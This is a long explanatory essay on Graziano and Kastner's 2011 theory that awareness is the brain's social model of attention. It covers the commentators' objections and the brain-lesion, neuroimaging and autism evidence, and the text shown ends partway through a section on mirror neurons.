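# Graziano and Kastner's 2011 paper on awareness as a social model of attention

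## What did Graziano and Kastner propose in 2011?

In *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, the Princeton neuroscientists Michael Graziano and Sabine Kastner (2011) proposed that awareness is the brain's simplified model of attention. Neuroscientists have long asked what distinguishes the information a person is conscious of from the great deal that the brain processes unconsciously. Graziano and Kastner started from the fact that people keep track of what others are attending to, which helps them guess what those others will do next. Their hypothesis was that the brain systems that attribute awareness to other people also attribute it to oneself. On this view, someone who says "I am aware of the cup" is reporting the output of the same social machinery that could have produced "Bill is aware of the cup".

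Graziano turned to consciousness in 2008, after about ten years studying how the brain handles the space around the body and about ten more studying how it controls movement (Bernstein, 2016, *In Our Heads*). He first set out the idea in a short book for the general public, *God Soul Mind Brain* (Graziano, 2010), where he traced people's perceptions of their own consciousness, of other minds and of gods to brain machinery that evolved for social intelligence. Fellow neuroscientists pressed him for a version in a peer-reviewed journal. He wrote it with Kastner, his wife, who had co-written one of the reviews of attention on which the article relies.

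*Cognitive Neuroscience* published the proposal as a discussion paper, with ten short commentaries by other researchers and a reply from Graziano and Kastner. Several of the commentators had their own theories at stake. Chris Frith and Peter Carruthers had put forward social accounts, and Christof Koch had co-authored one of the theories that Graziano and Kastner found inadequate.

### Attention, awareness and two regions of the brain

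In the paper's sense, attention is a competition between representations in the brain. The senses deliver far more than the brain can process in depth, so representations of different things compete, and the winner gains strength at the expense of the rest. A bright light or a sudden movement can win because it is conspicuous. A person's goals can also affect the outcome, as when someone looking for a red coat favours red things. The winning representation is the one most likely to drive behaviour. Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, a later statement of the hypothesis, point out that this competition starts in the circuitry of the eye and continues at every later stage.

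Awareness is what people report when they say they are conscious of something. It nearly always accompanies attention, but the two sometimes occur separately. In 2006 Yi Jiang and colleagues reported that pictures viewers could not see still affected where their attention went, and that the effect depended on the viewer's gender and sexual orientation. Such experiments are hard to do cleanly, and researchers still argue over individual cases. Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026), in *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, flashed a cue to one eye and then a letter to the same eye or the other. Their volunteers could not reliably tell which eye had received a stimulus, yet they responded roughly 10 milliseconds faster when the cue and letter went to the same eye a tenth of a second apart. Gayet (2026), in *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain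 the perceptual advantage*, objected that a flash makes the stimulated eye briefly dominant, which would speed the response without any shift of attention. Gayet nonetheless accepts that substantial evidence supports the wider separation of attention from awareness.

Graziano and Kastner needed attention and awareness to be separate, because otherwise there would be nothing to explain. They also needed the separation to be slight, because a complete one would leave it unexplained why the two usually occur together. Treating awareness as a model of attention fits these facts rather well, since a model usually tracks the thing it represents but sometimes fails to.

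Graziano and Kastner also relied on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, such as the way green looks or a toothache hurts. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report and reasoning. A theory can explain access well without explaining experience at all, and most disputes over the 2011 paper involve this problem in some way.

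Graziano and Kastner's proposal mainly involves two neighbouring brain regions, more on the right side than the left. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) is where the temporal lobe, at the side of the head, meets the parietal lobe above it. It becomes active when people work out what somebody else believes, and damage to it impairs this ability, which psychologists call theory of mind. The superior temporal sulcus (STS), a groove next to the TPJ, has cortex that responds to the direction of another person's gaze and to the movements of living things. Even plain geometric shapes on a screen activate the STS if they seem to move with a purpose rather than mechanically. Some researchers give both regions a more general role in attention, and this dispute matters a good deal for the brain evidence.

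### What earlier theories left out

In *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Sattin, Magnani and colleagues (2021) counted 29 theories of consciousness in articles from 2007 to 2017 alone. Before Graziano and Kastner's paper, Nicholas Humphrey, Michael Gazzaniga, Frith and Carruthers had already linked consciousness to social ability in different ways. Graziano and Kastner granted that people who turn their social machinery on themselves could gain self-knowledge, which would let them report their own moods, goals and beliefs. But they adopted an objection from Koch and Francis Crick that a story about oneself is one more piece of information and does not explain how anyone becomes conscious of it. It explains even less about how a person becomes conscious of a colour or a touch, which need not be part of any story about the self.

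Graziano and Kastner found a similar gap in theories based on how information spreads through the brain, which they said describe what people are aware of but leave out awareness itself. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, pieces of information compete for a place on something like a theatre stage, from which the whole brain can use them. Crick and Koch suggested in 1990 that information enters consciousness when neurons in different regions bind it together by firing in synchrony. Giulio Tononi identifies consciousness with information that is massively linked. Such theories help explain why the contents of consciousness are so rich and connected.

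Tononi could fairly reject the complaint as it stands, because on his account the linked information is consciousness, with nothing missing. Graziano and Kastner's answer relies on the fact that people can report awareness itself as well as its contents. They inferred from this that the brain must hold specific information about awareness. However, they did not want to discard the older theories. They proposed that a brain-wide pool of information may well exist, and that the social machinery adds awareness to it.

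### The five points

The authors summarised the hypothesis in five steps:

1. When someone says "I am conscious of X", some system in the brain must have computed the information behind the statement. That goes for the consciousness as well as for X, so consciousness is itself computed information.
2. People routinely compute that others are aware of things. The awareness they attribute to another person is their reconstruction of that person's attention, and it probably depends on a network of brain areas that evolved for social information.
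3. The same machinery that computes "Bill is aware of X" also computes "I am aware of X".
4. Awareness is a perceptual model, which is richer than a proposition that one could put into words. Among other things it has a location: people perceive Bill's awareness as coming from Bill, and their own as coming from inside themselves.
5. People have fuller and more continuous data on themselves than on anyone else, so the model of their own awareness is more detailed and closer to the threshold of detection.

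Either of these claims could be true without the other. Awareness might be a model of attention even if the brain used one system to model its own attention and another to model other people's. A single system might also track both without producing experience. The paper's title and much of its evidence concern the shared machinery, but its claim to explain consciousness depends on the idea that awareness is a model of attention. Graziano and Kastner called none of their evidence conclusive.

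### Abel, Bill and the coffee cup

In their main example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup. The representation of the cup has won the competition in Bill's visual system, so its signal is strong and likely to guide his next action, such as reaching for the handle. This is attention, a physical process in Bill's head that Abel cannot see.

Abel's social machinery builds a model of Bill's mind from cues such as gaze, posture, facial expression and tone of voice. The model includes the information that awareness is present, that it comes from Bill, and that it is aimed at the place where the cup is. This is physically wrong, because light travels from the cup into Bill's eye and nothing travels from Bill to the cup. Still, the notion that something comes out of the eyes when people look is widespread, and Graziano and Kastner took it as a trace of the way the brain depicts attention. The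 model leaves out the optics and the neurons and replaces them with something vague that reaches from a person to an object, which is enough to predict that Bill is about to pick up the cup.

The proposal also covers the case where Abel and Bill are the same man. His social machinery always has at least one person to model, himself. When he attends to the cup, it models his attention as it would anyone else's. The model's contents are the same except for the source: awareness is present, it comes from me, and it is directed at the cup. If asked whether he is aware of the cup, he consults the model and answers yes. If asked what he means by awareness, he consults it again and might describe "a feeling, a vividness, a mental seizing of the stimulus". On this hypothesis, he is describing his own attention in the only terms his brain's simplified model of it provides.

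The step from Abel modeling Bill's attention to Abel modeling his own needs more explanation than it first appears to. Abel infers Bill's attention from outward cues, mainly where Bill's eyes point. He does not watch his own eyes, so his model of himself must use other signals. Graziano and Kastner held that people have more complete data about their own attention than about anyone else's, but they gave little detail on what those data are or how machinery tuned to faces and gestures would use them.

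### The feeling of being stared at

One could also reasonably doubt that people perceive another person's awareness. They might instead infer that Bill is aware. The question is hard to settle in ordinary conversation, because words, expressions and gestures are all present at once. Graziano and Kastner therefore picked a case with almost no other cues, the uncanny sense that someone behind you is staring at you. This sense has the same three parts as Abel's model: awareness is present, it comes from a place behind you, and its target is you.

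The feeling of being stared at is an illusion, at least as a way of detecting stares. Scientific American's *The Feeling of Being Stared At* describes an experiment that the psychologist J. E. Coover published in 1913, after his questionnaires showed that most people report the feeling. Coover sat behind ten believers for a hundred trials each and rolled a die to decide whether to stare at them for 15 seconds or look elsewhere. They guessed right 50.2 per cent of the time, about the same as chance.

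The failure gives the hypothesis some support, because it shows that people can have a vivid impression of another mind's attention when no such attention exists, and perception is known to produce similar errors. But the case illustrates the hypothesis more than it proves it, because the feeling of being watched can be explained without a perceptual model. In 1898, Edward Titchener attributed it to nervousness about what is behind us. People who believe they are being watched begin to fidget, which makes others look up and seems to confirm the belief. Muth and colleagues (2017) asked people to imagine an embarrassing situation while looking at the faces of various creatures. The more people credited a creature with the ability to reflect on the situation, the more strongly they felt watched. So the feeling does depend on attributing a mind to the watcher, but we can't tell from such ratings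 whether the attribution is a perception or a judgement.

### Perceiving attention and thinking about it

Graziano and Kastner stressed that difference because it separates their proposal from theories built on metacognition, or "thinking about thinking". People can know things about their own attention in the ordinary way, such as that they concentrate badly after lunch. A perceptual model, by contrast, forms involuntarily, updates continually and does not depend on what the person believes. Graziano gave a good example of such a model when he discussed his 2010 book with Ernest Dempsey in *Michael Graziano*. White light is a mixture of all the colours, but people see it as purer than the colours and cannot change that perception at will.

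Graziano and Kastner likened the model of attention to what Block calls phenomenal consciousness, and the ability to consult the model and put it into words to what he calls access consciousness. Their use of "access consciousness" is slightly narrower than Block's, since it covers access to the property of being conscious rather than to information in general. Not everyone agreed that their theory avoided metacognition. Frith, in a friendly commentary, still called the mechanism metacognitive, and Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto restated the theory so that the brain attaches a *concept* of awareness to what it perceives. There is a real disagreement over whether awareness is more like a concept or a colour, and the paper's claim to explain experience itself depends on awareness being more like a colour.

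The emphasis on attention also lets a social theory cover more than self-awareness. If social perception dealt only with other people's beliefs and feelings, turning it inward would reveal only one's own beliefs and feelings. But predicting what Bill will do next requires knowing what has caught his attention, which may be a cup, a noise, a smell or a private worry. The machinery that tracks Bill's attention can also track one's own, so Graziano and Kastner argued that people can be aware of anything they can attend to.

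Graziano and Kastner made no assumption about whether people first learned to model others or themselves, and presumed that the two abilities evolved at the same time. Several commentators nevertheless took them to mean that people learned to model others first and only later applied the skill to themselves. Jonathan Smallwood called the proposal one-directional, and Michiel van Elk and Olaf Blanke argued against giving social perception priority over perception of one's own body. Graziano and Kastner did want to avoid the reverse order, in which awareness arises for unknown reasons and people then understand others by comparison with their own experience, because it assumes awareness instead of explaining it. Andrews and Miller (2025) make a stronger evolutionary claim in *The social origins of consciousness*, arguing that consciousness first served to let early animals coordinate with their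 group. The 2011 hypothesis requires only that a brain able to model others' attention also uses that machinery to model its own.

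## Why would a model of attention amount to conscious experience?

A brain could presumably model its own attention and still feel nothing, so Graziano and Kastner needed a further argument that such a model amounts to conscious experience. Most researchers have asked how the brain produces experience, a step that Graziano and Kastner labelled Arrow A. Descartes thought that a mind could never be made of physical substance, and philosophers now call the question of why brain activity comes with any experience the hard problem. Graziano and Kastner attributed the long tradition of pessimism about explaining Arrow A to a limit of human imagination, since nobody can picture what it would look like.

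Graziano and Kastner recommended starting with Arrow B, which runs from consciousness to the brain, rather than Arrow A, which runs from the brain to consciousness. People talk about consciousness, so whatever it is, it must be able to affect speech. Scientists can study that effect by ordinary methods, which they can't do with Arrow A.

### The argument from report

Their reasoning goes like this:

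1. People report being aware, as well as what they are aware of.
2. To report that awareness is present, a person must first have decided that it is.
3. The brain's decision machinery takes only information as input.
4. So when people decide that they are aware, what they assess is information that some system in the brain has generated.
5. The consciousness that people decide they have is therefore itself information.

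The second and third steps draw on research into how the brain judges visual motion. Some neurons in the visual system signal movement in particular directions. Others collect these signals and trigger a response when the evidence for one direction is strong or consistent enough to cross a threshold. Graziano and Kastner proposed the same two stages for awareness. The social machinery around the TPJ and STS generates signals that represent awareness, and a decision process, perhaps in the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, assesses whether they are strong enough. This process decides whether awareness of an apple is present in the person, which is a separate question from whether an apple is there. A soul or a life force could affect this decision only if something first turned it into neural signals.

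But the comparison with motion also shows where the argument is weak. A report that a ball is moving depends on neural signals about motion, but the ball's motion is not a neural signal. Similarly, a report of awareness is good evidence that the brain holds information about awareness, but it does not show whether awareness is that information or the thing the information describes. The fifth step therefore needs more support than the first four, which are hard to reject for anyone who thinks speech has ordinary physical causes.

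### Is the difference only one of labels?

Graziano and Kastner themselves raised the objection that consciousness might emerge from brain activity and not itself be information, while the brain encodes information about it that lets people report it. They replied that nothing is wrong with this account and that it differs from their own only in its labels. In their theory, the brain has attention, an emergent property that is not information, and also a representation of attention. People who look inward can consult only the representation, so they describe that, even where it differs from attention.

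Graziano and Kastner compared the brain's description of its own awareness to a book whose text describes it as a fire-breathing dragon rather than a book. The object is still just a book, but it contains false information about itself. On this view, people who describe their awareness as a private essence inside the body are reporting a useful but inaccurate description of attention, so there is no more need to explain how neurons produce that essence than how paper produces fire.

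Graziano and Kastner use the dragon analogy to argue that experience exists and is information, but the analogy supports a different conclusion. Only the printed description of the dragon exists, so if experience is like the dragon, it does not exist in the form people describe. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers considers the general idea that consciousness is the set of internal states by which people attribute special states to themselves. He objects that this seems to confuse two levels, because consciousness is supposed to be what such states are about.

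I doubt too much weight can rest on the word "labels" either way.

People who say that experience emerges from the brain do not mean attention by "experience", since attention could presumably occur in a machine that feels nothing. Replacing experience with attention is a substantive claim, and the argument from report does not establish it, because that argument implies that the brain has information about something without identifying what.

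The case for attention rests on how closely it accompanies awareness. Chalmers suspects that awareness is a simplified model of something broader, such as perception or mental representation in general, because people naturally assume they are conscious of whatever they perceive, attended or not. In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) answers critics who point to things seen out of the corner of the eye. He argues that attention can spread away from where the eyes are looking, and that people often miss objects in plain view that they aren't attending to. This is a fair reason to think that awareness is a model of attention rather than of perception in general.

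It is also unclear why a simplified model should make attention seem nonphysical. The model leaves out the neurons, but leaving something out is different from depicting it as absent. Chalmers illustrates this with an old stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she appears headless. People often see a body without seeing its head, but they do not usually conclude that the head is missing. Introspection also reveals no neurons behind people's beliefs, yet their beliefs do not seem mysterious to them in the way that pain does.

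The argument from report is still a problem for anyone who thinks that experience is more than the brain's processing. If information about attention fully explains why people claim to have experiences, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those claims were also true. Chalmers takes this worry seriously, and his preferred reply is that an explanation can leave out something that plays a causal role. One can explain a computation in the brain without mentioning neurons, though neurons carry it out, and experience might carry out some of the brain's processing in a similar way. He admits that it is far from clear how.

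In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano (2024) objects that neurons would need some way to detect the feeling itself, as well as the physical process behind it, and nobody has found such a detector. This is a serious objection to the view that experience is something beyond the physical process, but a much weaker one to the view that experience is some physical process, since neurons can respond to physical processes in the usual way.

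### Why awareness feels like something

Graziano and Kastner accepted that a machine might work out the answer "I am aware" without any inner experience. They doubted that anyone could tell the difference by introspection, because a person who insists "but I really do feel it" is only answering another question. But they offered a partial account of why people describe awareness as a feeling.

Because the model of one's own awareness places its source inside the body, the account treats the model as a kind of bodily perception, like a stomach ache, the turning of a joint or a sensation of cold. It therefore shares associations with touch, temperature and pressure. When Abel does a sum in his head and then considers what that was like, he compares his thinking with bodily sensation, finds them similar, and says that thinking feels like something. The sense of being stared at has a related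 explanation. The awareness belongs to someone else but is directed at one's own body, so people report feeling it on the back of the neck.

Graziano and Kastner called this idea speculative and said it did not fully explain conscious experience. It would explain why people talk about awareness in bodily terms. But comparing awareness to a stomach ache helps explain experience only if stomach aches already feel like something, and why they do is part of the original question.

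### How awareness attaches to a green apple

People are aware *of* things, most of which lie outside the body. Graziano and Kastner guessed that when someone reports being aware of a green apple, the visual cortex represents the apple and its colour, the social machinery represents awareness, and the brain binds the two together. They borrowed the idea of binding from Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, which concerns how the brain joins colour, shape and motion into one object. Without attention, the brain may combine these features wrongly.

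If awareness acts as one more feature, people should need attention to be reliably aware of an object, but should be able to attend to it without awareness. Experiments broadly fit this pattern. Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that people can be aware of things at the margins of attention. Graziano and Kastner replied that such awareness tends to be vague, as when someone senses that something is wrong but cannot say what. They interpreted it as awareness not yet firmly attached to an object.

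This idea is attractive, but it rests more on everyday impressions than on experiments. If binding awareness to an object requires attention, the two would usually occur together even if awareness were *not* a model of attention. Their close relationship is therefore weaker evidence for the main hypothesis that awareness represents attention.

### Why this information and not the liver's?

In his commentary, Koch agreed that consciousness is information but asked what distinguishes conscious information from the rest. The liver's enzymes carry a lot of information about the blood, and about 100 million neurons in the gut monitor the acidity of the digestive tract, yet nobody is conscious of either. Graziano and Kastner called the criticism irrelevant because they had proposed that consciousness is one specific type of information, computed by a specific brain system.

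The reply identifies the information but leaves open why that information, rather than any other, should involve experience. Graziano later gave a fuller answer, using blood flow in the brain as an example. People cannot introspect on its pattern because the brain apparently builds no model of it that they can consult. The same could be true of the liver and the gut. This explains well enough why people don't report such things, but Koch asked about consciousness as well as report.

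Koch also objected that the theory covers only where attention is directed. Abel could follow Bill's gaze with a simple map of locations, but Abel is also conscious of the cup's colour and texture. A strong smell may have no clear location, and no outside observer could work out the precise location of a toothache. Graziano and Kastner answered that location is only one aspect of the model, which also covers attention to smells and thoughts.

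The reply answers the charge that the theory is only about space. The toothache remains difficult for a *social* theory, which does not yet specify what data people use to model their own attention. The reply also did not address Koch's example of patients with Balint's syndrome, who cannot locate objects in a scene but are still conscious of whatever is at the centre of their gaze. On the 2011 hypothesis, the model of awareness includes a target location, so it is unclear what the model contains in these patients.

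### What the feeling adds

Frith supported the proposal but asked how an unconscious process could be the source of awareness, since people work out where others are looking automatically and often without being aware of it. Graziano and Kastner replied that when Abel's brain models Bill's attention, it attributes awareness only to Bill. For Abel to be aware that he is tracking Bill, his brain must also model his own attention as directed at Bill's. So the theory predicts that people attribute awareness to others largely without noticing.

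This is a good answer to the question. But Frith also asked what the feeling of being aware adds to the ability to compute what people are attending to, and the reply did not address this. Frith's own view was that consciousness lets people share their experiences, and he cited evidence that two people who do so can perceive more accurately than the better of the two alone. Yet sharing seems to require only that people can report what they perceive, so much the same question applies to his view.

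The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman argued that because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, natural selection would have removed the machinery of consciousness if it did nothing useful, much as fish trapped in dark caves lose their sight. He described a 1995 experiment by Philip Merikle and colleagues, who briefly showed people a word, then its first letters, and asked them to complete the letters with a different word. When the word appeared for a quarter of a second, they usually managed this. When it appeared for a twentieth of a second, they often could not report it, and they completed the letters with that word more often than chance would predict. Bridgeman concluded that consciousness lets people follow their own plans instead of responding to whatever is in front of them.

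The longer exposure also gave the brain a stronger signal, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of awareness. Graziano and Kastner agreed with Bridgeman that consciousness affects behaviour and must have evolved for some use, but they did not discuss his experiment or his suggestion that consciousness is a form of working memory. Graziano and Taylor Webb were more definite about the use in *The attention schema theory*, proposing that the brain controls its attention better if it has a simplified model of that attention. This gives the model a use, but whether the feeling also has one depends on whether it is anything more than the model.

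### Which animals are aware?

The neurophysiologist David Leopold asked whether animals without humans' social circuits would have a fundamentally different kind of consciousness. He noted that little was known about these circuits outside primates, although sheep have neurons that respond selectively to faces. Graziano and Kastner replied that awareness does not require a full theory of mind. In their view, an animal that can model another's attention knows what awareness is, and an animal that models its own attention is aware. They accepted that consciousness is therefore probably widespread, and left the question of which species are conscious to experiments.

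An animal might be able to model its own attention without being able to model the attention of others. Graziano later argued that any creature able to direct its own attention must have some model of it, and guessed that most mammals and birds have one. He based this argument on the control of attention and did not mention social life. If so, a solitary animal could be aware without ever modelling another mind. The claim that humans use one system to model both their own attention and other people's therefore has to rest on evidence from the human brain.

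## Does the brain evidence show one system for self and others?

If one system models both other people's attention and one's own, damage to it should impair a person's own awareness. It should also respond when the person's own attention shifts, and build a model of the person's own mind. Graziano and Kastner found published evidence for each of these predictions, though they called none of it conclusive. They ran no experiments of their own, so they reinterpreted studies that other researchers had designed for other purposes. At least one of those researchers disagreed with the reinterpretation.

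### Neglect after brain damage

Hemispatial neglect is the condition that comes closest to a loss of awareness. After damage to the right side of the brain, patients may fail to notice or report anything on their left, whether by sight, hearing, touch or memory. Graziano (2001), in *Awareness of space*, described people who shave half of the face, dress half of the body or copy only one side of a picture. Graziano and Kastner thought neglect was arguably the best evidence for their hypothesis, because an especially severe form most often follows damage to the right TPJ.

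Neurologists had traditionally attributed neglect to damage higher up, in the parietal lobe. *Spatial awareness is a function of the temporal not the posterior parietal lobe* (Karnath, Ferber and Himmelbach, 2001) challenged this by comparing patients who had neglect, partial blindness, both or neither. Patients with both tended to have large lesions that were centred on the parietal lobe and usually extended into the top of the temporal lobe. Those with neglect alone had smaller lesions centred on the top of the temporal lobe, and the few with blindness alone had parietal damage that spared the top of the temporal lobe. This pattern implied that the temporal damage caused the neglect and the parietal damage caused the blindness.

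Mort, Malhotra and colleagues (2003), in *The anatomy of visual neglect*, came to a different conclusion from finer scans of 35 patients. Among patients with strokes affecting the artery that supplies most of the side of the brain, all those with neglect had damage to the angular gyrus, in the lower parietal lobe. Only half had damage to the superior temporal gyrus, the ridge just above the STS. They also pointed out that Karnath's site was in the middle of this ridge, some way forward of the part that researchers sometimes count as TPJ. This complicates Graziano and Kastner's account, which treats both sites as parts of one social system.

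Graziano and Kastner suspected that the two sides had studied different patients, because clinicians use different tests for neglect. In line cancellation, the patient crosses out short lines scattered over a page, and someone with neglect misses those on the left. In line bisection, the patient marks the middle of a long horizontal line, and someone with neglect marks it too far to the right. Graziano and Kastner argued that only cancellation measures awareness. A patient who bisects a line badly still knows that the line is there, so the error may come from a bias in attention. Patients selected by cancellation tended to have damage in the temporal lobe, as the hypothesis predicts.

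Graziano and Kastner therefore predicted at least two kinds of neglect. Damage to a network in the parietal and frontal lobes would disrupt the control of attention, while damage to the TPJ and STS would disrupt the brain's model of attention. This distinction might also reconcile two older explanations of why neglect affects one side of space. Some researchers think the hemispheres compete to direct attention, so damage to one lets the other dominate. Others think the right hemisphere represents both sides of space and the left hemisphere only the right side, so damage to the right hemisphere leaves the left side unrepresented. Graziano and Kastner suggested that the first explanation describes the control of attention and the second describes the brain's model of it.

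Line bisection and target cancellation seem to pick out somewhat different patients. Karnath and Rorden (2011), in *The anatomy of spatial neglect*, cite a study in which 40 per cent of patients with the core symptoms bisected lines normally, and several in which poor bisection was associated with damage further back in the brain. But Molenberghs and Sale (2011), in *Testing for Spatial Neglect with Line Bisection and Target Cancellation*, gave both tests to 44 stroke patients and found a correlation of 0.76 between the scores. Poor scores on either test were associated with damage to the angular gyrus. Only six of the 44 patients met the criteria for neglect, so the study is fairly weak evidence against a division.

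A bigger problem is that cancellation may measure search at least as much as awareness. Karnath and Rorden describe the core of neglect as a bias in where patients look and search. Patients' eyes and heads turn to the right by default, even in complete darkness, where nothing on the right could hold their attention. Karnath and Rorden suggest that the damaged areas normally combine signals from the eyes, ears, neck and balance organs to work out how the body is oriented in space. A patient whose sense of "straight ahead" has moved to the right may leave the left-hand lines uncrossed because he never looks at them. If so, temporal lesions can cause neglect without damaging any model of attention.

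Karnath and Rorden link damage to the TPJ itself most closely to extinction, in which a person can report a single item on either side but misses the left one when two appear together. Graziano and Kastner cited a 2006 experiment in which magnetic pulses over the right TPJ produced symptoms of neglect, but Karnath and Rorden describe the result more narrowly, as performance resembling extinction. Extinction is a sort of failure of awareness, but it looks very much like the left item losing a competition with the right one, and that competition is what Graziano and Kastner mean by attention.

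### What losing the model should look like

Carruthers and Picciuto accepted most of the theory but thought that Graziano and Kastner had misjudged what it predicts about neglect. They argued that if a patient's brain lost its model of attention while attention itself still worked, information about things on the left should still win the competition and reach the systems that control speech and action. The patient should be able to cross out lines on the left and quickly report that a line is there, but should lose the ability to think about the experience, for example to distinguish how something looks from how it is. On reflection, the patient might even deny having experienced a line that he had just reported.

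People with neglect, by contrast, miss the lines themselves. Carruthers and Picciuto concluded that neglect comes from damage to attention systems that happen to lie near the social ones.

Graziano and Kastner replied that this objection makes awareness a by-product with no effect on behaviour, which is impossible because people can report being aware. This is unfair, because Carruthers and Picciuto predicted changes in what patients would say and judge. Graziano and Kastner also inferred that awareness and attention must reinforce each other, because awareness represents attention and attention strengthens representations. On their view, losing the model would weaken attention and badly impair behaviour.

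This answers the objection only by adding the assumption that the model helps sustain attention. In the five points of the hypothesis, awareness is a model of attention, and a model can describe a process without helping to sustain it. The assumption is plausible, and Graziano later relied on a version of it when he argued that the brain needs the model to control attention. But it makes neglect less useful as evidence. If losing the model also disables attention, patients who have lost the model will look much like patients with direct damage to attention, and researchers can't tell from the symptoms which has happened. Attention also can't depend completely on the model, because people sometimes attend to things without being aware of them.

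### Attention signals in the TPJ

The TPJ and the adjoining part of the STS become more active when something unexpected happens, especially on the right side of the brain. Maurizio Corbetta, Gordon Shulman and others considered these regions part of a general attention network, in which case they would not be specifically social. Graziano and Kastner thought this evidence was compatible with their theory. If the social machinery models a person's own attention, it has to update the model whenever attention shifts, so it should be active even in tasks that involve nobody else.

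An area that helps to move attention, rather than model it, would also be active whenever attention moves, so this activity fits either account. A model of attention should also follow deliberate shifts and steady concentration, but the responses that Graziano and Kastner described were mostly to surprising events.

Another possibility is that two neighbouring areas do the two jobs and ordinary brain scans blur them together. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, examined this with much sharper scans than an earlier study that had found substantial overlap. Twenty-one volunteers read stories about people's false beliefs and, for comparison, about photographs, drawings or maps that no longer matched reality. In a separate task, they pressed a button when an asterisk appeared, usually on the side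 an arrow had just pointed to. When the arrow had pointed to the wrong side, they took about 37 milliseconds longer because they had to redirect their attention.

The area that responded to beliefs and the area that responded to misleading arrows overlapped by only about 2 to 8 per cent, at their edges. The response to the arrows also peaked 6 to 10 millimetres higher up in the brain than the response to beliefs. Scholz and colleagues concluded that the regions are adjacent but distinct, and that there is no need to assume a common psychological mechanism.

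Graziano and Kastner described this result mildly, as overlapping activity with separate peaks. They asked why the two functions would be so close together if they were unrelated, since the cortex tends to group related functions. In their view, working out what people believe and tracking what people attend to are different parts of social perception, which adjacent areas of cortex could handle. Scholz and colleagues also allowed that the regions might be neighbours because their functions are related.

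Adjacent brain areas are weak evidence that the *same* machinery does both jobs. However, the scan did not test that claim directly, because it compared thinking about another person's beliefs with shifting one's own attention. The hypothesis predicts an overlap between tracking another person's attention and tracking one's own, and Graziano and Kastner cited no scan that compared these two.

### Out-of-body experiences

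In 2002 Olaf Blanke and colleagues electrically stimulated the right TPJ of an awake person, who had an out-of-body experience, the illusion of floating outside one's own body. Other researchers have shifted healthy people's sense of where they are by manipulating what they see and feel in virtual reality. Magnetic pulses over the right TPJ disrupt people's ability to imagine themselves in a different position.

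Graziano and Kastner argued that if awareness simply emerged from the activity of neurons, there would be no obvious reason for it to seem to have a location. Yet people feel that it is inside them, and stimulating the right TPJ can apparently change where it seems to be. Graziano and Kastner inferred that the brain computes a location for awareness and can get the location wrong, as in any kind of perception.

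It is reasonable to infer from the stimulation that the right TPJ helps to locate the self, but the hypothesis also requires evidence that the region produces awareness. Someone who seems to look down on her own body is still aware of what she sees. The stimulation changed where she felt herself to be but left her awareness otherwise intact.

Graziano and Kastner also mentioned scans of people answering questions about their own feelings and beliefs, which show activity in the TPJ, the STS and especially the medial prefrontal cortex. They sensibly gave these scans less weight. Researchers compare brain activity during two tasks, and people are aware of something during both, so the comparison removes any activity involved in awareness itself.

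Blanke was not persuaded by this use of his work. He and Michiel van Elk argued in a commentary that consciousness depends first on how the brain combines sight, touch and balance into a sense of one's own body, and that awareness of other people comes later. Babies show awareness of their own bodies within the first few months, but theory of mind develops gradually from about the fourth year. Brain scans also suggest that taking one's own perspective and taking someone else's involve different networks. Van Elk and Blanke added that awareness has at least two locations, the place where people feel themselves to be and the point from which they seem to perceive the world. Some neurological patients experience these in different places.

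They also explained the feeling of being stared at in terms of the body. In 2006 Blanke and other colleagues had used stimulation to produce the illusion of another person nearby, whose position changed with the patient's own. The patient may therefore have been perceiving her own body in the wrong place. This example does not clearly favour either side, because mistaking oneself for somebody else would be an odd error for a brain that modelled the two quite separately.

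Graziano and Kastner agreed with most of the commentary but denied that a model of the body is a form of consciousness. They argued that a brain could simulate its body in detail and still lack awareness until it also modelled attention. This argument is consistent with their theory, but it doesn't address the evidence from infants or brain scans.

Graziano and Kastner could have used part of their answer to Leopold, that awareness requires a model of attention but not a full theory of mind. The classic test of theory of mind requires children to understand false beliefs, which is harder than noticing what someone is looking at, so awareness might develop long before children pass the test. But they would still need evidence that babies use the same system to model their own attention and other people's, and they offered none.

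### Autism

Rogier Kievit and Hilde Geurts proposed a test that does not require locating anything in the brain. If one system serves both self and others, people who have difficulty understanding other minds should also have difficulty understanding their own. Autistic people often find it hard to infer what others think or feel. About 50 per cent of them have severe alexithymia, difficulty experiencing their own emotions, compared with 10 per cent of the general population. In another study, autistic children had normal bodily responses to emotion but differed from other children in what they reported feeling.

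Kievit and Geurts also described evidence that one ability can be impaired without the other. One group of researchers found that autistic people's problems with emotional awareness were unrelated to their problems in thinking about minds. Another found that autistic people had as much empathy as other people once the analysis accounted for alexithymia. The second finding still suggests that people who have trouble feeling their own emotions have trouble sharing other people's, but it links both problems to alexithymia, which many autistic people do not have.

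Graziano and Kastner treated autism as support for their theory and did not address the evidence of dissociation. They asked whether autistic people should show some deficit in consciousness, and answered that they do. Yet at the end of the same reply they wrote that the theory does not predict that every autism-like social disability causes a loss of awareness, because it concerns only the machinery that models attention. That clarification is fair, but it also means the figures on alexithymia do little to support the theory.

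Those figures also concern awareness of emotions, whereas the theory covers awareness of anything, including objects such as coffee cups. Bridgeman wrote in his commentary that people with severe autism seem conscious of events but not of the self. If he was right, people can be conscious of events without being able to understand other minds, though they might still need a model of attention.

### Mirror neurons, borrowed touch and visions of the dead

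Simulation theory offers another account of how people understand each other. Mirror neurons, first found in macaque monkeys, become active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. On this theory, Abel understands Bill's joy by producing a version of it in his own brain. Graziano and Kastner objected that Abel would have no way of telling whose joy it was, and that he couldn't start the simulation without some idea of what Bill was feeling. They proposed that the TPJ and STS supply a first guess, tagged with a location that shows whose mind it describes, and that mirror neurons then add detail.

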